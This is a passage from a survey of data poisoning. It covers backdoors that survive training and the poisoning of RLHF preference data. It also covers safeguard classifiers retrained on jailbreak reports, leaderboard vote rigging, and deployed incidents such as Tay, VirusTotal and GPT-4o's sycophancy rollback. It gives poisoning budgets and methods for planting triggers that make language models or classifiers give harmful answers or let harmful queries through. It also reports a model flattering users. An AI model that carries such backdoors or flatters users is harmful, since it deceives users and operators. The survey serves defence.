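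In longer tests, backdoors weakened at different rates depending on how the poison was mixed into the batches, even though all of them worked almost perfectly at first. One weakened faster than another initially but was stronger after 3,000 clean updates. A single measurement soon after an attack may therefore be a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the kind of later training. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive supervised fine-tuning. But they cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors planted after pretraining survived safety training, particularly in larger models. For continual learning, Ariffin and colleagues cite *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) as evidence that a backdoor can last through later tasks even if the attacker poisons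 only one task.

Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve a backdoor, because they protect weights or outputs that were important for earlier tasks, whether or not the network learned them from clean data. A replay memory that contains poisoned examples has the same effect, because the network keeps relearning the backdoor from them. A clean memory should help erase false associations that its examples contradict, but it contradicts a backdoor only indirectly, because clean examples never contain the trigger.

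### Comparing retention rules under attack

None of these experiments compares a reservoir, a memory of recent examples and class quotas under the same attack. Ariffin and colleagues compared a proportional memory with a "class-balanced" one, but only on clean data. With the 10% memory in the four-stage test, the two gave identical results to four decimal places. The two may have been nearly the same, because Ariffin and colleagues describe the balanced memory as keeping the same percentage of each class, which also reproduces the stream's proportions. Liu and Ditzler did not use stored examples, and Pawlak and colleagues did not vary how they filled the memory.

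A direct comparison would train the same network on the same stream with memories of equal size, changing only the retention rule. The attacker would control a fixed share of the incoming examples and have no access to the memory. Since the best time to attack differs between rules, the experiment would need to test an early burst, a late burst and a steady attack, each with the same total number of injected examples. It would also need an attacker who knows the rule and uses it to choose the timing and labels, because a burst that works well against a memory that discards its oldest examples first could make reservoir sampling look safer than it is.

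The researchers would run each test with false labels and with a backdoor, and record accuracy, attack success and the number of injected examples in the memory. They would repeat every test with several random seeds, since the number of injected examples a reservoir admits may vary widely between runs. They would also use a stream with drift to measure how much each rule's protection reduces the network's ability to adapt.

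To separate the memory's effect from that of the weights, researchers could copy the network and its memory at several points after the attack and compare three conditions. In the first, they would continue training with the memory unchanged. In the second, they would delete the injected examples and continue training. In the third, they would train a new network from scratch on the cleaned memory. If only the new network lacked the backdoor, changing the retention rule would not be enough to remove it from a network that the operator updates incrementally.

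## Experiments on human labels and reward data

An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers supplies the label, and often the question too, whereas a spammer usually depends on the recipient to label the message. It is also hard to show that a rating is false. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters legitimately disagree, so there is no true label to check a rating against.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such ratings in two stages. The operator first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people later rate the new model's answers, the first round of ratings affects which answers they see in the second. This loop can correct the effects of poisoned data or entrench them. Suppose a model has started to praise a certain brand for no reason. Honest raters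 can mark down the praise if one of the two answers they compare leaves the brand out, but if both answers praise the brand, the comparison gives no information about the praise.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer the rater preferred. Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

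P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The predicted probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the gap between their scores, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If many people vote on the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

An attacker needs fewer votes to reverse a close judgement than a lopsided one. If 100 clean votes split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the log-odds gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. An attacker who adds 21 votes for B, 17% of the new total, makes the count 60 to 61 and the gap −0.02. If the clean votes split 90 to 10, the same reversal takes 81 added votes, or 45% of the total. In general, when a fraction p of the clean votes favour A, the attacker needs slightly more than (2p − 1)/(2p) of all votes.

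An attacker who can change stored votes needs only 11 flips in the first case, because each flip moves the lead by two. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives how a flip affects training. A vote for A pushes the gap up with strength 1 − P, and a vote for B pushes it down with strength P. Flipping a vote therefore changes the push by exactly 1, whatever the current scores are.

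Simulations of a public leaderboard show that a few votes can change the order of closely ranked models. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by Bradley-Terry scores, which it calculates from users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), 163 hostile votes pushed the fourth-placed model down to fifth, although it had 19,307 votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. The attacker had to submit about 10,000 prompts to cast the 163 votes, because the target model rarely came up.

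A reward model is usually trained on each pair only once and generalises from the wording, so votes on similar pairs take the place of repeated votes on the same pair. If only the attacker uses a trigger, there are no clean votes to counteract it, as with the backdoors described earlier.

### From the reward model to the language model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a rater who adds a secret word to some prompts and then prefers the more harmful answer. The experiments used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset.

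*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a public set of 330,000 pairs of answers to make LLaMA-7B give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. To avoid damaging the model's safety, the attack flipped pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer but a clean reward model scored the two similarly.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned two public datasets by adding pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising one of six subjects, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They used FLAN-T5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model.

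| Experiment | Poison | Reward model | Language model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 4% of pairs | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73% to 30% | Backdoor failed |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% of pairs | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73% to 28% | Backdoor worked, even on new topics |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 5% of labels flipped | Preferred the longer answer in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% | Average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens |
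| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% of pairs added | Preferred poisoned answers to good clean ones 80% to 95% of the time | Attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases |

In all three experiments, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by about one percentage point or less. An operator who tested each new reward model on a trusted set of ordinary pairs would have missed all of these attacks.

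In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model was much easier to poison than the language model. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42%. That is slightly worse than guessing, so at this level of poisoning the trigger mostly removed the preference for safe answers instead of reversing it.

The second stage is harder to attack because the attacker cannot write the language model's answers. Training reinforces a harmful answer only if the model happens to produce one on a prompt that contains the trigger, and only one prompt in 25 contains it when 4% of the data is poisoned. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the operator reuses the raters' prompts in the second stage. Fresh prompts would not contain the trigger, so they would probably have stopped the backdoor there. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when they ran the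 second stage twice over the data or limited the attack to one harmful topic.

Praise for a company needs no trigger, so the reward model can reinforce it on every prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model by best-of-N sampling. They had the language model generate 32 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best one, and trained the language model on the selected answers. They repeated this three times.

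Selecting from 32 answers can quickly make an opinion more common. If each answer contains the wanted opinion with probability q, at least one of the 32 contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^32, which is 28% when q is 1% and 82% when q is 5.3%. A reward model that always picked such an answer would therefore raise the opinion's frequency from 5.3% to 82% in the next training set. The real reward models were less consistent, but the wanted opinion at least doubled in frequency after one round in most of the experiments. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the language model's initial answers contained the opinion. Praise spread further than criticism, and in ten of the 12 cases of praise, at least 95% of the final answers contained it.

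Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the language model's initial training data and the reward data. When they instead used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few answers with the opinion the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained that opinion. They recommend taking the two kinds of data from different sources so that a single poisoned source cannot affect both stages.

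The percentages in these experiments may overstate what a careful attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method that takes a poisoned dataset and searches for one with fewer flipped labels that produces the same reward model.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without using a separate reward model.

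The evidence on whether this makes poisoning easier is mixed. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) tested label flips on DPO, both random and chosen with the help of a clean model. According to *SAFER* (2025), poisoning 0.5% of pairs was enough to plant a harmful backdoor, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of pairs, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers the model wrote. This can happen when training depends on the relative probability of the two answers. If the preferred answer stays at 1% while the rejected one falls from 1% to 0.1%, the model has learned a tenfold preference but still rarely gives the preferred answer. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked a small model that answers questions about images, and poisoning 8% of the data succeeded in 66% to 98% of tests, depending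 on the task.

Ordinary users who can only prompt a model and vote on its answers can still poison training on that feedback. They can write a prompt that sometimes produces a false statement and upvote only the false answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *LLM Hypnosis* on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using the training method KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

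One attack tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false description 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 73% even when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. Dilution therefore helped little, as with the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The effect on open questions was mostly weaker. On questions about the animal and the news, the model reverted to its original answers for most of the poison levels tested, and even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where the model wrote an insecure connection in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it could already do than to make it accept a new claim.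 They describe the results with DPO as comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions.

### Safeguard classifiers retrained on reports

Some providers use a classifier to block harmful prompts before a language model answers them. When a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) appears, the provider needs to update the classifier quickly. In the Rapid Response method, a language model writes variants of each reported jailbreak, and the classifier trains on them as unsafe examples. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has adopted the method and tests what an attacker could do by submitting poisoned jailbreaks.

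The attacker is in the same position as the spammer in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, because everything the attacker submits enters the training set with the same label. Huang and colleagues retrained LlamaGuard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier, on 3,000 ordinary queries and 3,000 variants of 900 reported jailbreaks. They poisoned 18 of the 900 reports (2%), which supplied at most 1% of the training examples.

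This was enough to make the classifier falsely refuse almost any type of harmless query the attacker chose. It rejected 100% of multiple-choice questions in one test and 98% of questions about professional law in another, compared with almost none after clean training. In attacks on five academic subjects, it rejected an average of 77.8% of questions on the target subject and 4.7% on the others. An operator could easily overlook such an attack, because if law questions make up 1% of traffic, rejecting nearly all of them raises the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point.

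The damage to harmless queries in general is less clear, because Huang and colleagues report a false refusal rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned in one place, and 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned in another.

The same number of poisoned reports could also make the classifier let through up to 96% of harmful queries that contained a trigger chosen by the attacker. The step that writes variants gives each report more influence, but the attack also worked without that step. It also worked on a much smaller classifier.

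A separate language model that screened the reports caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, about two of the 18 poisoned reports would get through on average, but an attacker who could send 175 would still get about 18 past the screen. For one type of attack, the screen missed 24% of the poisoned reports. In one test, replacing the model that writes the variants with one trained to ignore hidden instructions cut false refusals on law questions from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues did not adapt their attack to this defence, and they expect a stronger attacker could get past it.

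There seems to be no comparable published experiment on content moderation classifiers that learn from users' flags. If staff check each flag before training, mass flagging of harmless posts should do little damage. However, the attack on Rapid Response passed a similar check because the submissions really were jailbreaks. A moderation system might likewise be vulnerable to posts that break the rules but also carry features the attacker wants the classifier to learn.

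### Repeated labels, test questions and account limits

Asking several people to judge each pair makes a lone attacker less effective, but mainly where honest raters agree. Suppose three raters choose between A and B by majority vote. If 90% of honest raters prefer A, A wins 97% of the time when all three are honest and 81% of the time when one always votes for B. If only 60% prefer A, one hostile rater cuts A's chance of winning from 65% to 36%.

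Colluding raters can get around repeated labelling if they can choose what to judge. Suppose ten of a company's 100 raters collude. If the company randomly assigns three raters to each pair of answers, the colluders have a majority on about 2.6% of pairs, or 0.7% with five raters per pair. If raters choose their own pairs, the colluders can control any pair they like. Random assignment would also have disrupted Rando and Tramèr's attack, in which the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. They mention having one person write and another judge. An honest second rater would have correctly labelled the answers to prompts containing the trigger.

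Raters may also collude for reasons they consider legitimate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to pull the final model towards their own views. It cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF combines preferences much as a Borda count does, a voting method that awards points by rank. Voters can gain under this method by ranking their favourite's strongest rivals lower than their true preferences would place them.

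Hidden test questions, whose answers the operator already knows, catch careless raters more reliably than they catch attackers. A rater who gives wrong answers at random 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 test questions. An attacker who gives wrong answers only when a trigger is present will pass all 20 unless one of them contains the trigger.

Limits on votes per account work like the per-source caps described earlier. The study of leaderboard manipulation also proposes logins, rate limits and bot checks. None of these measures stops 21 real people from agreeing to cast the 21 hostile votes in the earlier example.

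*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests other defences, including a filter that discards votes for a model that was unlikely to win based on past results. With a 20% cutoff, this filter would remove all ten honest minority votes from a 90 to 10 split, but none of the 21 hostile votes from the 60 to 40 split, because a vote for B is not surprising there. The paper concludes that thorough defence against vote rigging is difficult.

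### Reliability weights and honest minorities

An operator can also keep every vote but give more weight to reliable raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from pairs that several people have judged, and uses the estimates to control how strongly each pair affects training. The paper reports that this improves alignment. The method works best with genuine rater identities, which one of the paper's two datasets lacks.

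The main objection is that an honest minority can look unreliable. Suppose the operator weights each rater in the 60 to 40 split by how often the others agree. Raters who prefer A agree with about 60% of the others, and those who prefer B with about 40%, so the weighted count is 60 × 0.6 to 40 × 0.4, or 36 to 16. This exactly doubles the majority's lead on the Bradley-Terry scale, from 0.41 to 0.81. Once 21 hostile votes have made the count 60 to 61, the weights slightly favour the attacker's side and double its lead instead. Estimating reliability over many pairs reduces this problem for people who disagree only occasionally, but probably not for a group whose values differ consistently.

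Checking whether raters are consistent over time is fairer to minorities, because it compares each rater only with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect no stable preference, and that operators should check for one before deciding how to combine ratings. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

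That figure shows how much the choice of filter matters, but not which verdicts were right. Consistency is also a poor way to detect attackers, since someone who always votes for the same brand is consistent. To protect minorities and stop attackers, an operator therefore needs evidence beyond the votes, such as how accounts were created and who assigned the pairs.

### Robust losses and filtering by loss

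A robust loss changes the training formula so that wrong labels do less harm. A simple version assumes that a fraction ε of labels is wrong at random, so A's expected share of the votes is ε + (1 − 2ε)P instead of P. With ε = 10%, a 60 to 40 split gives a gap of 0.51 instead of 0.41, because the formula accounts for some votes going to the wrong side.

This correction cannot undo a one-sided attack. When B leads 61 to 60, the corrected P is still below one half for any ε below 50%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) therefore designs losses for an attacker who has a fixed budget of flips and may choose which labels to flip. In this example, no formula can recover the clean majority from the counts alone, because 121 honest votes could have split the same way.

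Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the 5% of examples with the highest training loss. The average answer length fell from 86 tokens to 77, compared with 63 without an attack, so the filter reversed about 40% of the increase. However, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The flipped labels were on close pairs, where a flip causes only a moderate loss, so many of them passed the filter. The filter probably also removed some correct labels that taught the model about safety, which would explain the rise in harmful answers.

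### Judgements whose standards change

Human judgements can change without an attack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgements and that these shifts affect the reward model. If a deadline affects many raters at once, their similar errors could look like collusion.

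The retention rule determines how quickly an attack or a real change in opinion takes effect. Suppose a working set holds 1,000 votes on closely similar pairs, and 60% of the votes favor A over B. In one case, an attacker supplies every new vote and always chooses B. In the other, honest opinion reverses, so 60% of new votes favor B. The table shows about how many new votes it takes for the expected majority in the set to switch to B.

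| Rule | Attacker sends every vote | Honest opinion reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest-out | 167 | 500 |
| Random-out | 183 | 693 |
| Reservoir, after 10,000 votes | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The attacker changes the majority faster than honest voters do under every rule because the hostile votes are unanimous. Compared with oldest-out, the reservoir slows the attack by a factor of 12 but slows honest change by a factor of 20. Mixing old and new preferences is a compromise. If 21 of the latest 100 votes are hostile, the answer that honest voters prefer loses by about 47 to 53, but adding 100 older clean votes makes it win by 107 to 93. The same mixture would also hide a genuine shift of that size. These figures come from arithmetic alone, since none of the experiments above compared retention rules.

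The best rule probably depends on what has changed. Old jailbreaks remain harmful, so there is good reason to keep examples of every known type in a safeguard classifier's training set, with a quota for each. A reward model needs recent pairs even if standards stay the same, because it has to score the current language model's answers. If raters' tastes change gradually, time-biased sampling with a cap per rater would let new opinions in while limiting any one account's influence. If the operator rewrites the rating guidelines, a vote's age matters less than whether it was cast before or after the change.

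With preference data, the operator can also keep a pair and replace its judgement instead of evicting the pair. When the guidelines change, raters can judge the stored pairs again, so the operator keeps the variety of prompts and loses only the outdated labels.

New judgements can also help distinguish an attack from honest change. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies a similar problem in assistants that remember users' preferences, and finds that checking where a memory came from works well for untrusted channels but not when the user and the attacker write the same kind of sentence. The operator of a reward model can instead recruit new raters at random. If stored votes have moved from 60–40 to 40–60, a sample of 100 new judgements would show which split is closer to current opinion, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

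## Reports from deployed systems

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns from users who mark messages in the spam folder as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to shift the filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

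These spammers have more power than the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, where the victim always trained on attack mail as spam. Because they send the spam and also control accounts that receive it, they can choose both the message and its label. They can therefore train the filter to treat the words in their own advertisements as harmless.

Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through, or how Google chooses which reports to keep for training. One defence he recommends is to cap the number of reports counted per user, like the per-source caps described earlier, or to give less weight to each further report from the same user. If the n-th report from an account has weight 1/n, a thousand reports from one account count as about 7.5, but single reports from a thousand accounts still count as 1,000. Bursztein notes that rate limits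 across the industry have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

He also recommends that, before putting a new classifier into service, the operator run it alongside the old one on the same traffic to compare their decisions, and require it to classify a curated "golden" set correctly. Both checks suit this attack because it has to change the verdict on a lot of mail to be worthwhile. Like the trusted sets described earlier, they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the attacker had not yet used.

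Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, raises a similar concern about its own spam filter on its research site, Securelist. It considers poisoning far more dangerous to one of the filter's models than inputs designed to fool that model, because outsiders cannot interact with the model directly.

### What is known about Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two other messaging services. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft suspended the Twitter account within 16 hours, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

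Tay has become a standard example of data poisoning and is listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, attributes the failure to users who told Tay to "repeat after me". It claims that their messages skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay later used the same language unprompted with innocent users.

Microsoft's statements neither confirm this nor rule it out. The day after the launch, the company said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), it apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time.

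The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day of the attack on Tay from public posts. Users of the message board 4chan started trying to provoke Tay at 11:00 but had little success for almost six hours. At about 16:50, someone discovered that "repeat after me" made Tay post any text, and five minutes later another user shared instructions. The blogger first wrote that Tay absorbed and reused the repeated text, but withdrew this claim after finding no evidence of reuse. At least one offensive tweet was not prompted by the command, and the blogger thought it looked like a clumsy sentence generated from a large body of existing text.

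The blogger had no access to Tay's code, so this analysis can't rule out learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised the bot would get smarter with use, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". That could mean Tay remembered each user separately, in which case one person's messages might never have affected its replies to anyone else.

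Outsiders therefore clearly made Tay publish offensive text, but it is not clear whether that text entered any data Tay learned from. If the command caused the worst tweets, removing it would have prevented them, but no rule about which training examples to keep would have.

A less famous chatbot may be a better example. Exploring Possibility Space quotes its developer, who wrote on an online forum that the bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He traced this to one abusive user in the logs. He left the bot running instead of resetting it, and a few months later it still made racist remarks, but much less often. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with a system that keeps all its data, so that later examples slowly dilute the poisoned ones.

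### Poisoned malware feeds

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files, partly through VirusTotal, a Google service that collects information on uploaded files and shares it with the companies. Their automated systems produce signatures from the files, which are the patterns their products use to recognise malware. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, so an attacker can affect many companies' data at once.

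On 6 March 2013, Microsoft's systems received hundreds of crafted files. The next day, its products began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

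The slides for Batchelder and Jia's 2013 talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe how an attacker took clean programs and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into the part of the file that holds resources such as icons. Microsoft's system misclassified these files as disguised malware and generated a signature from their clean code, so the signature also matched legitimate programs. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works in much the same way.

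About 300 crafted clean files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April. These files were designed to share a short checksum with other files, and they almost caused another false alarm. Microsoft did not identify the attacker, who uploaded both sets through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

Microsoft then changed its systems to detect crafted clean files automatically and use only a narrower type of signature for them. That type had relied on the short checksum, so Microsoft made it require a match with a longer hash as well. The company also asked those sharing files to say where the files had been found, and began monitoring customers' automatic reports for anomalies.

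The slides also give some detail about retention, which such reports rarely do. They list "recency weighting" and curated samples as remedies for stale data, but give no figures. As the earlier calculations showed, recency weighting also favours a burst of examples added just before training.

#### Files that did harm months later

In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky's chief executive described a slower attack on the company's own systems (Kaspersky, 2015). He wrote that over several months in 2012 the company received several dozen copies of legitimate programs, including the Steam games client, to which someone had added malicious code. The company's systems stored these copies as malware.

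The false alarms began in November, when the programs' makers released updates. The new versions closely resembled the altered copies in the database, so Kaspersky's products blocked them. The injected examples had done no visible harm until clean data drifted towards them. Deleting the oldest entries might have removed them in time, but it would also have removed old malware, which, like old jailbreaks, is still dangerous.

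Kaspersky changed its detection algorithms to prevent similar errors. Kaspersky Lab (2015) added in a statement that the main antivirus companies had met privately in October 2013 to compare what they knew, and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

#### Accusations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters published an accusation that Kaspersky had carried out such attacks itself. In the version published by iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two anonymous former employees claimed the company had spent more than ten years secretly sending doctored files to VirusTotal to harm rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The company denied ever running such a campaign, and its chief executive called the accusations "complete nonsense". Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Batchelder declined to comment on any role Kaspersky might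 have played.

In an undisputed public experiment, Kaspersky arranged for VirusTotal to show ten harmless files as flagged by Kaspersky. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies were also flagging files from the set. The head of Dr.Web, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test, sending modified clean files to a testing laboratory and openly describing them as clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did so a week later.

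These experiments show a weakness in collecting several labels for each example. A majority vote is more reliable than a single rater only if the raters judge at least partly independently. If 14 companies copy one verdict, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and an attacker who fools the first company may not need to fool the others.

The evidence on filtering is weaker. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four times a year for about four years, and stopped after the company introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came in early 2013, but Microsoft was still receiving crafted files that October, so the attacks had not stopped altogether. Either the filters discouraged the attacker or the attacker lost interest in AVG for another reason.

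In a case that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020 and calls "VirusTotal Poisoning", researchers found many variants of one ransomware program among the submitted samples. Someone had produced them with a tool for rewriting code. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, some variants could not run but still received the label of the original ransomware family.

### Expired domains

The attack through expired domains described earlier is called split-view poisoning because the people who compile a dataset and its later users see different content at the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* measured how exposed real datasets were.

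| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 | Minimum downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the domains hosting the images had expired in the meantime.

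To count downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to those domains. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they returned an error message instead of an image.

To test how much damage an attacker could do, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of tests. In another test, the attack made a safety filter classify an image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

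The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC-3M they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements in place of the images. In LAION-400M, about 175 million of the 408 million images had changed within five months of release, and none of the few thousand domains they examined looked malicious. A small attack would be hard to find among so many harmless changes.

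Because of those changes, a strict cryptographic hash check would also discard 62% of the CC-3M images that were still online in 2023. Of the dataset's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million remained online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

Six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, adopted image hashes after the researchers' warning. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also have to be checked at download. FaceScrub and another set of face images already included them, but among the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one checked them.

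### Predicting Wikipedia's snapshots

The calculations of timed bursts assumed that an attacker knows when training data will be collected. For Wikipedia, an outsider can work this out from public records. The researchers call it frontrunning when someone edits an article just before the official copying process reaches it.

Wikipedia announces when each copying run starts but not when it reaches each article. Its edit history shows which edits were included in the last copy. The run must have reached each article after the last edit that the copy includes and before the first one it leaves out. Those two edits may be days apart, but each of several parallel workers copies its articles in numerical order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. The researchers fitted a straight line to these ranges and estimated each article's copying time with an average error of at most 27 minutes.

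Each run takes about as long as the last to reach a given article, so this estimate also gives the next copying time. An attacker who aims to edit the article an hour before the predicted time has a reasonable chance of success, because about 32% of reverted edits stay up for more than an hour. Of the 35 other language editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than English. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the time at which each article is copied varies less.

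The remedies described earlier, copying in random order and holding each copy for a day, also have limits. An attacker with several accounts can restore an edit after a volunteer removes it, or choose an article that few people watch. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared, but the paper does not report any change to the schedule. According to *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, agencies from allied governments named frontrunning as a threat in joint guidance in May 2025.

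### The GPT-4o rollback

User feedback can damage a model even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

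OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change "may have played a part", and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

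The account supports the claim that ratings contributed to the problem, but not that they caused it on their own. OpenAI did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without the new signal, or disclose the signal's weight, the number of ratings or how long it keeps them. It also did not report any coordinated voting, so this case provides little evidence about how many hostile ratings would have a similar effect. The laboratory upvote attacks described earlier are better evidence on that.

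The case is more informative about testing. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, judging it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results were good. But if people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will also do well in a test that uses their ratings. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, because none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

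Bursztein's golden set would have helped only if it had included examples of excessive agreement. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and add an optional trial phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Restoring the old model removed the effect on users, but OpenAI did not say whether it kept the ratings for later training.

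### Quiet attacks and unpublished rules

Public reports over-represent attacks that cause a visible failure. Microsoft investigated because customers' printers stopped working properly, and Tay's messages were public from the start. A backdoor that lets one message through each month would cause no complaints and no drop in accuracy. The four attempts Bursztein reports are only the large ones that Google noticed, so the true number may be much higher.

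Lists of known cases also mix attacks with research. The memo by INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent "real-world" cases: Tay, the work on Wikipedia and LAION, a 2018 study of poisoned medical data on the drug warfarin, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. The researchers who studied Wikipedia and LAION did not poison either. A chatbot that repeats a claim from the Pravda network may have found it through a web search, so the repetition alone does not show that the claim was in a model's training data.

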